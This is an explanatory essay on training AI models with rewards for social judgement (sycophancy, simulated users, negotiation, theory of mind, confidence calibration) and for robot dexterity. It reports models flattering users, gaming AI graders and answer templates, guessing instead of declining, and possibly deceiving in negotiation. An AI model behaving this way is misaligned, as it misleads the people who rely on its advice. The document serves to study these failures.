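Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the replies too sycophantic. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Griffin (2025) reports in *This new AI benchmark tests how much AI sucks up to you* that a team from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford built a test called Elephant and found language models consistently more sycophantic than people.

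The comparison with people shows that the problem is real, but it is weak evidence about the cause, since models could also have learned flattery from the text they imitate. The GPT-4o case is better evidence about training, because a single update made the behaviour noticeably worse.

Sycophancy is difficult to measure because some agreement is good manners. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, ask whether a model that validates a user's feelings is only adapting its style or also distorting the facts to win approval. Someone can tell a friend "I can see how much this café means to you" and still give a frank estimate of its chances, but raising that estimate to please the friend would be sycophantic.

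Warmth and deference often go together. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* tested 13 small open models playing 275 characters, each with 4,950 prompts designed to elicit agreement. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters were significantly more sycophantic. The other four showed no clear link, so a model can be friendly without being less honest.

Sycophancy was still a problem in 2026. Kelley and Riedl tested nine leading models on advice, moral judgement and debate. Information about the user made the models more emotionally aligned with that user, but its effect on their independence of judgement depended on the role they were playing. Knowing more about a person can help a model give better advice and also flatter more precisely. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Grant Sanderson complained that models call a student's question insightful when a good teacher would notice the confusion behind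 it and reframe the question.

The newest models also have trouble working out what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very high in intelligence and very low in wisdom. Mowshowitz says the model solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing answers that AI graders score highly, but struggles to tell what the user meant. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". Mowshowitz's judgement rests on users' reactions and personal experience rather than a controlled test, but it is consistent with what one would expect from strong training against imperfect graders.

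### Rewards from simulated people

Where raters judge too early and see too little, a simulated person could instead react throughout the conversation. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to play users who needed emotional support. Each user had a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator reasoned about how the user would feel and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward was the final score divided by 100.

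The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 scenarios, in conversations of up to ten turns. The table shows results with PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplified. A conversation failed if it ended with an emotion score below 10.

| Model | Emotional support score | Failed support conversations | Everyday chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 |
| Trained to reply directly | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 |
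| Trained to reason first | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 4% | 83.3 |

The best of the trained models nearly matched a leading model of the time on emotional support but remained far behind in everyday chat, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to the training situation. Its mathematics score fell by only about a point.

The same simulator model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the rewards and graded the tests, so the gains partly measure how well the trained model learned to produce responses that DeepSeek-V3 scores highly. Wang and colleagues call the rewards verifiable because the simulator derives each one through set reasoning steps, but these steps make the rewards consistent without ensuring that they are correct. In support of the rewards, earlier work found that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about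 relationships.

A larger concern is that the score leaves out what happens after the chat. The model was prompted to improve a friend's mood or bring the two closer. During training, it used much more praise and empathy, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. That may be right for someone who is grieving. But a reward based on mood at the end of the chat gives the model little reason to mention the risk to the café owner, because the simulated friend never runs out of money.

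The researchers also trained models with a more demanding simulator, whose users revealed less about their feelings and needs and accepted 33% of the model's strategies instead of 52%. The model that reasoned first reached only 66.4 on the standard test, and the one that replied directly reached 19.8. Even when tested with the demanding users, both did worse than the models trained with easier ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that reserved users gave too little feedback for a weak model to find out what worked. A model has the same difficulty with a mathematics problem on which every attempt fails.

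### Negotiation and the missing verdicts

A negotiation has a clearer aim than comfort, but its final result doesn't show which remark helped. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, worked with simulated conversations between two characters with private goals. A judge, GPT-4o, scored how fully a character had reached its goal, on a scale up to 10. It then reread the finished conversation and gave each remark a share $\mathcal{A}$ between 0 and 1 for its contribution. With a goal score $G$, the reward for remark $t$ was

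$$r_t = G \cdot \mathcal{A}_t.$$

In a conversation that scored 9, a remark with a share of 0.8 would receive a reward of 7.2, and an empty pleasantry with a share of 0.1 would receive 0.9. The full method calculated similar rewards for maintaining the relationship and for seeking information, put all three on a common scale and averaged them. A reward model learned to predict this averaged reward from the conversation so far, and GRPO used its predictions to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

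The trained model outperformed imitation only when GPT-4o rated remarks knowing how the conversation ended. With these ratings it scored 7.81, compared with 6.76 for a model that only imitated GPT-4o's conversations. When GPT-4o rated remarks without seeing the ending, the trained model scored 6.69, slightly below imitation. Giving every remark in a conversation the same reward resulted in a score of 5.61.

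Yu, Qi and colleagues also asked people to score the models. *Sotopia-π*, in the first row below, is an earlier method that combined imitation with training on the model's own conversations.

| Training | GPT-4o's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| *Sotopia-π* | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Reward for goal, relationship and information | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Human ratings also improved with training, but by about half as much as the ratings from GPT-4o. The two extra rewards added 0.60 points to GPT-4o's ratings and only 0.09 to the human ones. The improvement held with five different AI judges and five conversation partners, which Yu, Qi and colleagues take as evidence against reward hacking. But different AI judges may share the same preferences, so the human ratings deserve more weight.

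A model can also reach its goal while behaving badly. The researchers note that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better deal. Rewarding good relationships discourages this only if the judge notices the deception or the other character discovers it before the conversation ends.

### Learning what other people believe

Perhaps a model would handle people better if it first learned to keep track of what they know. Psychologists call the ability to work out other people's beliefs, wishes and intentions theory of mind. One advantage is that some questions that test this ability have answer keys. If Anne leaves the room and Ben then moves her ball from a basket to a box, the correct answer to "Where does Anne think the ball is?" is the basket. This is a first-order question. "Where does Ben think Anne will look?" is a second-order question, and each extra layer of belief adds an order.

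Early results looked excellent. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score to 84.5% on Hi-ToM, a set of such stories, compared with 69.0% for GPT-4o. A half-billion-parameter model improved from 23.8% to 85.8% on fourth-order questions, although it had been trained only on questions up to the third order.

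Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, examined whether such gains carry over to other tests. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on every combination of three sets of theory-of-mind questions, with 900 examples from each. Training on FANToM, which uses natural-sounding conversations, raised accuracy on similar questions from 27% to 91.5%. On OpenToM, which they kept out of training, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, and the original model scored 59.2%. Even on the FANToM conversations, the trained models hardly improved when asked to list everyone who knew a fact instead of answering a yes-or-no question about one person's belief.

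The Hi-ToM results suggest what the models had learned instead:

| Training on Hi-ToM | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| Fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |

The trained models did best on the hardest questions, and training on those alone nearly halved accuracy on the easiest. A person who could follow four layers of belief would find one layer easy. A program generates the Hi-ToM stories from templates, so Sarangi and Salam think the models learned a pattern in the templates that predicts the answer more reliably at higher orders. This probably also explains the tiny model's 85.8% on fourth-order questions.

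These experiments used one small model and at most a few thousand examples, so larger models might not fail in the same way. The results still show that an exact answer key isn't enough. The verifier was always right about where Anne would look, but it could check only a narrow kind of question, which the model learned to answer in a narrow way.

### Confidence, which can be scored

People who give advice should convey how sure they are. This part of social judgement has a much better verifier, because a program can check whether their confidence was justified whenever the question has an answer. Ordinary RLVR gives models no reason to be honest about their confidence. A lucky guess earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a model never loses reward by guessing.

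The Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to judge forecasts, measures the error in a stated probability. If a model gives its answer a confidence $q$, and $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the score is $(q-a)^2$, and lower is better. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from the usual reward. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

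$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

Take a question on which the model's best answer is right 60% of the time:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A model gets the highest average reward by reporting its true probability of being right. If that probability is $p$, its average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

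Not every scoring rule that rewards honest confidence has that second property. With log loss, the penalty is $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence would then average $0.60 - 0.67 = -0.07$. It would score higher, at 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds 1, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also explains.

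Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model states 90% confidence in a group of answers and gets 60% of them right, that group's gap is 0.30.

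| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions, and its calibration error and average Brier score were both 0.37. A model with that error rate would get the same scores if it claimed to be certain every time. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the six unfamiliar tests, RLCR halved the original model's calibration error, while training only for correctness increased it.

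A model can have no calibration error and still not help anyone decide which answers to trust. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time could state 62% confidence in every answer. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. This happened 69% of the time after RLCR, compared with 50%, the rate expected by chance, after ordinary training. Even with this improvement, users would see many confident mistakes.

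Leading models differ widely in this respect. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests models on factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including refusals, so it measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it lacks the right answer.

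| Model and effort setting | Date | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | September 2026 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | September 2026 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October 2026 | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | November 2026 | 59% |

The September figures come from an Artificial Analysis (2026) article on GPT-6 Astra, the October ones from the firm's article on Gemini 4 Carbon, and the last from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise from 51% to 59% may partly reflect a different set of questions. The drop from 92% to 51% came before that change, and accuracy did not fall with it.

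A model can have a low guessing rate without being accurate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of only 8%. Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. This scoring favors answering whenever the model's confidence is above 50%. A doctor or a lawyer would want a much higher threshold. The developers haven't said what produced these differences, but the low rates show that current training doesn't have to lead to frequent guessing.

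### Poor rewards or too little experience

Progress has been slower here than in mathematics, possibly because the rewards are poor. Another possible explanation is that the skill takes long experience with real people, which a model doesn't get from text and simulations.

The results on confidence favour the first explanation. Once Damani and colleagues had an exact score for how accurately a small model reported its uncertainty, the model improved quickly without interacting with people. Patel's account of bad AI writing, given on the Dwarkesh Podcast, also supports this explanation. He argues that models judge writing badly and mistake an essay for a good one because it has all the expected features. Sanderson suspects that they can tell a mediocre student essay from a strong one, but not a strong one from something people would choose to read. If so, training with a model as the judge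 would improve writing only until the judge could no longer detect differences in quality.

Patel also described an attempt that is harder to explain this way. Andy Matuschak and a collaborator tried to get language models to write good flashcards for long-term study. They used reinforcement learning on open models, and long prompts and step-by-step reasoning with the best closed model, but none of it worked well. Patel thinks this is hard because a good card depends on what the reader will be thinking three months later. Models' failure to learn a general theory of mind from perfect answer keys also suggests that better scoring won't be enough if the training tasks are narrow.

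Sanderson proposed that people have an advantage that reading can't supply, because they can use their own minds and bodies to simulate someone else's. As an example, Sanderson cited a vaguely remembered experiment in which people became worse at reading facial expressions after Botox injections froze their own faces. This would be a deeper obstacle for models than a lack of experience, but understanding others can't depend entirely on such simulation. People give useful advice to others whose lives are very different from their own, and Patel often prefers a model's explanation of a familiar concept to a human expert's.

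The two explanations overlap, because experience teaches a manager partly by showing how earlier conversations turned out. An employee who thanked the manager for a gentle talk may still be making the same mistake six months later, and one who left angry may come back to say that the warning helped. A rater who compares two replies doesn't see these later results.

A company with a popular chatbot could test how much those late verdicts matter. It could ask consenting users whether a piece of advice had helped, once on the same day and again three months later, then train one copy of a model on the first answers and a second copy on the later ones. Both copies would then advise new users, and raters who knew how things had turned out would compare the advice. If they preferred the second copy's advice, poor rewards would be a large part of the problem. If they rated the two equally, the missing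 experience would look more important. Even the later answers would be imperfect, because people whose cafés failed may blame honest advice, and people who never opened one can't know whether it would have succeeded.

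## Physical dexterity

Engineers can train a model to imitate recordings of a person steering a robot arm through a task. They can then let the model practise with a reward for success, and time it on the same task before and after this practice. Speed is an especially useful measure because a robot that works faster than the person who steered it can't have learned that speed by copying.

Much of the recent work uses vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start from a model pretrained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on demonstrations from many robots.

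### What a real attempt costs

One robot making an attempt every minute would need about 69 days of nonstop work to make 100,000 attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made its first 100,000 text attempts in under 200 training steps, which would take a little over three hours if a computing cluster finished one step a minute. The robot would need ten years to match all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's attempts.

A hundred robots could make 100,000 attempts in 17 hours, and robots have practiced on that scale before. An early system called QT-Opt learned to grasp objects from over 580,000 real grasps, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026).

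But real attempts bring other problems that mathematics doesn't. Somebody has to put the parts back each time, or program the robot to do it. Cameras or people have to judge whether the attempt succeeded, so even a simple task has an imperfect verifier. The hardware also wears out, and trying new movements wears it out faster. *KinetIQ Ascend*, from Humanoid, a company that builds robots for factories and warehouses, describes one safeguard. When the force at a robot's wrist passes a limit, the robot stops and quickly retraces its last movements. This ends the attempt, so the robot also learns to avoid using too much force.

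A simulator avoids most of these problems, but it has to predict how objects stick, slip and bend when they touch. Small errors in these predictions can determine whether a grasp holds.

### A few hours of practice with a person's help

HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, needs surprisingly little practice. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train a separate model for each of a dozen tasks on real robot arms:

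1. A person steers the arm to record examples of success and failure, and the researchers train a classifier to tell them apart from camera images. Its accuracy is generally above 95%.
2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task.
3. The robot practises, and earns a reward when the classifier detects success.
4. If the robot gets stuck, the person takes over with a 3D mouse and then hands back control. This happens less and less as the robot improves.

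A robot trained with HIL-SERL learned to insert a memory card in 1.5 hours, enough time for at most about 1,100 attempts even at its final speed of 4.8 seconds per insertion. HIL-SERL can learn from so few because it stores every attempt and trains on it repeatedly, whereas GRPO continually needs new ones. Half of each HIL-SERL training batch comes from the person's demonstrations and corrections.

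For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained other models by imitation, with the same number of attempts and a similar amount of human correction. Corrections were impractical for flipping an object in a pan, so the imitation model for that task learned from 200 demonstrations instead. The researchers tested each model 100 times:

| Task | Practice | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time, imitation | Time, HIL-SERL |
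|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |
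| Average over all tasks | | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

The gain in speed comes from discounting, which makes a later reward worth less. A success after $t$ time steps counts as $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a success after 50 steps is worth 0.61 and one after 100 steps 0.37, so training favours quicker movements. Imitation does not favour speed, so it reproduces the demonstrator's hesitations.

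Luo and colleagues call these speeds superhuman, but the table compares them with imitation models, which learned from a person controlling the robot with a 3D mouse. Someone using their own hands would be much harder to beat. A hundred successes in a row are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which could mean several failures an hour on a production line.

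Reward alone wasn't enough. People supplied the first successes, and practice then made them fast and reliable. Without demonstrations or corrections, HIL-SERL scored 0% on all three tasks the researchers tried. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it scored 100% on flipping, 48% on the memory card and 0% on the dashboard. Imitation didn't improve much with more demonstrations either, since ten times as many left its success rate on flipping at about 46%.

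Later systems still depend on this kind of help. *ReF-HIL* (2026) started each of its five tasks with 20 human demonstrations and then relied on a person's corrections. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) points out that HIL-SERL and similar methods must learn the whole task through reinforcement learning, including any easy parts, and do little to prepare a robot for changes in what it sees.

### Folding laundry and making espresso

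The company Physical Intelligence used practice to improve a large VLA. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, then used its own attempts and some human corrections to specialise it in folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes or making espresso.

These tasks take minutes, so a verdict at the end gives little information about which movements helped. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the value function, to look at the scene and predict how many steps remain until success. Each step costs 1 point, and failure brings a large penalty. The advantage of a stretch of $N$ steps is

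$$A = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $V(o)$ is the forecast from the camera images and the robot's position. Suppose the forecast is that a shirt will take another 1,000 steps, and 50 steps later it is down to 900. The advantage is $-50 - 900 + 1{,}000 = +50$, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the forecast. If the shirt had slipped and 1,100 steps remained, the advantage would have been −150.

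The training program then adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input, depending on whether the advantage passes a threshold. The model learns to predict the recorded movements in both cases. When the robot is in use, the input always contains the positive label. The training step is imitation, but the labels come from rewards, and the model can learn from bad attempts without repeating them.

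Amin and colleagues compared the final model with a version that, after general pretraining, had learned the task only from demonstrations. When making espresso and handling a varied pile of laundry, the final model had more than twice as many successes per hour and roughly half the failure rate. With T-shirts and shorts, the first version already succeeded most of the time, but two rounds of practice without human corrections still raised output by 50%. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

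Another test targeted a single recurring error. The researchers laid a T-shirt flat in a position from which the earlier model often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, again without corrections, the robot folded it properly 97% of the time. The earlier model sometimes got it right, so this is amplification of an existing ability, but it required no new demonstrations.

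People still judged every attempt, reset the scene and sometimes took over from the robot. Amin and colleagues describe their exploration as largely greedy, meaning the robot finds new solutions only through small random variations and human corrections. That works when the model already behaves sensibly, but it is unlikely to lead to a completely different way of doing the task.

### A movement nobody demonstrated

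A robot can make many more attempts in simulation than in the real world. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube using the equivalent of thousands of years of simulated practice and no human demonstrations. A conventional program calculated which turns would solve the cube, and a neural network learned how to make them. OpenAI couldn't simulate friction and contact exactly, so it randomly varied these and many other properties until the network could handle a range wide enough to include the real hand. The real hand solved the hardest scrambles only about one time in five.

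In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method developed for language models, to train a vision-language-action (VLA) model that controls simulated robots. They rewarded the model only for completing the task. Average success rose from 91.0% to 99.1% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, and from 38.3% to 68.8% on 12 harder tasks for two arms.

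An earlier version of the paper, *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), describes a movement the researchers call "pushcut". One task was to put a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, lifted it across and set it down. After reinforcement learning, the model sometimes pushed the can along the table instead. Both methods earned the same reward, so reinforcement learning did not favour the demonstrated one.

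The task's demonstrations could not have taught the model to push the can, but the pushing is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning expanded the model's capabilities. The VLA's earlier training on other robot data may have included pushing, and nobody measured how often it pushed cans before reinforcement learning. It already completed the task 28.1% of the time before reinforcement learning, and 61.2% afterwards. The reward also checked only where the can ended up. Pushing is a sensible shortcut with a closed can, but it might spill an open one, and the reward would not detect the spill.

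The same paper tested how much imitation the model needs first, using five of the two-armed tasks:

| Demonstrations per task | Success after imitation | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

With no demonstrations, every attempt failed, so there were no successes for GRPO to reinforce. On easier tasks, a few demonstrations can be enough. On LIBERO, reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a model given one demonstration per task from 48.9% to 96.9%, higher than imitation achieved with 50 per task. OpenAI's robot hand needed no demonstrations, but it had far more practice.

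### New objects and new positions

A robot in a home or a warehouse will meet objects and layouts it never practised with. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, studied this in simulation, where an arm had to pick up an object and put it on a plate. They trained two copies of OpenVLA, an open model that contains a 7-billion-parameter language model. One copy was trained on 16,000 demonstrations, beyond which adding more stopped helping. The other was trained with reinforcement learning after a short warm-up on 140 demonstrations. Both copies trained on 16 objects and 16 tables.

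| Test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions as in training | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| New table | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| New objects | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| New wording of the instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% |
| New starting position of the robot | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% |

The reinforcement learning model did better in every row, but partly because its normal success rate was higher. With a new table, both models kept about 90% of their normal success rate, so reinforcement learning didn't make the robot less sensitive to appearances. With a new starting position, the reinforcement learning model kept 85% of its normal success rate and the imitation model only 43%. During practice, the robot had reached many awkward positions and learned to recover from them. The demonstrations contained no such recoveries, which leaves the imitation model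 open to compounding errors.

The demonstrations came from a motion-planning program, which follows similar paths every time. People would have varied their movements more and corrected their mistakes, so imitation may have done worse in Liu and colleagues' tests than it would have with human data.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always help a model handle new situations. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports a LIBERO experiment in which reinforcement learning rewarded another VLA for success on its original instructions and scenes. On two sets of altered tests, "Swap" and "Task", the model's scores stayed within 4 points of their starting values. Changes to the imitation training did raise those scores, and the gains mostly survived later reinforcement learning. *SimpleVLA-RL* found the opposite when it trained a model on nine LIBERO tasks and tested it on a tenth. In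 one case reinforcement learning raised success from 43.3% to 71.8%, while further imitation training lowered it. That model had seen only one demonstration of each task beforehand, so it had much more to gain. Variety during training may also matter. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the objects, tables and positions kept changing, so the model could not earn many rewards by memorising one path.

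Results from real robots are scarcer. In a June 2026 report from Humanoid, a two-armed robot picked items out of a cluttered container and handed them to a person. After about three days of practice with water bottles alone, its success rate with bottles rose from 80% to 98%, and it completed 85% more handovers per hour. It also handed over 40% more snack cans and 13% more soft bags per hour, although it had never practised with either.

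The model had already seen both cans and bags in its imitation training, so the test shows that practice with one familiar object can improve the handling of other familiar objects, but not that the robot can handle an object it has never seen. Output per hour also rises if the arm moves faster, so the gain on cans may have little to do with better grasping. The much smaller gain on bags fits this explanation, though Humanoid notes that the robot was already good with bags and that bags need a different kind of grasp.

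Humanoid sells robots and ran these tests itself, which is a reason for caution, but it took care over the comparison. During training, it used the original model for about a tenth of attempts to check whether the task itself had become easier. In one run the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the original model's reward rose just as much, so practice had achieved nothing. The figures for bottles, cans and bags all come from comparisons with the original model over the same period.

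Humanoid also used practice to make its robots faster at other tasks. One robot moved steel rings from a bin to a conveyor. Playing its movements faster reduced output, because the arm began to pull away before the gripper had closed. Humanoid instead raised the speed in steps and let the robot practise at each one. After five days it was moving 412 rings an hour, up from 291. In another task, lifting large containers with both arms, success rose from 77.6% to 98.9% and output from 122 to 279 an hour. At that pace the robot still fails about three times an hour. Humanoid's target of 99.9% success would reduce that to about one failure every three and a half hours.

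### Simulators or real robots

Researchers disagree about where robots should do most of their practice. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robotics to follow language models, starting with large-scale imitation and then using reinforcement learning in simulation. Robotics has no equivalent of the web to supply demonstrations, and imitation alone leaves models unreliable. Vedder thinks people can't keep correcting a robot on every new task until it works well enough, and instead proposes "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", which means recreating real situations in a conventional simulator, letting the model practise there, and putting the improved model back on a robot.

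OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may already provide part of the imitation stage. Vedder reports that it learned from recordings of human-controlled robots and from first-person video, and that it can control robots on basic tasks without further training. A model that sometimes succeeds at a new task from the start would give reinforcement learning successes to reinforce.

The difficulty is the last step, from the simulator back to the robot. *SimpleVLA-RL* tested this on four tasks with two real arms, after training entirely in simulation. Each model had 50 attempts at each task:

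| Task | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking bowls | 38% | 70% |
| Placing an empty cup | 2% | 10% |
| Picking up a bottle | 0% | 14% |
| Pressing a bell | 30% | 60% |
| Average | 17.5% | 38.5% |

Simulated practice more than doubled the robot's average success rate in the real world, to 38.5%, which is still far below what a factory needs. Some of what the robot learned carried over from simulation, but much of it did not. The trained model placed the cup correctly in 94.2% of simulated attempts but only 10% of real ones. With bowls, the drop was much smaller, from 75.8% to 70%.

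Humanoid prefers to train on real robots for this reason. It says that accurate simulation of grippers, objects and their contact is hard to extend to many workplaces, while a robot that practises on the real task avoids the mismatch between simulation and reality. The company also wants its robots to keep learning after delivery, treating each human intervention as a failure to avoid. It does use simulation to develop its methods, and routinely reaches 100% success there. Humanoid expects real robots to reach the same level with more practice, because the early part of a real training run followed the same curve as a simulated one. That expectation is optimistic, since the last few failures may come from details that the simulator leaves out.

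Whether simulation or real practice works better probably depends on how often the model already succeeds. Humanoid's robots already managed about 80% of bottle and container tasks, so a few days of real practice gave them thousands of successes to learn from. A robot that succeeds once in a thousand one-minute attempts would need about 17 hours for each success, so even an inaccurate simulator would have a large advantage. A developer could use simulation until the robot succeeds fairly often, then switch to real practice when the exact physics of a gripper closing on a bottle starts to matter. Humanoid is considering training in both at once.
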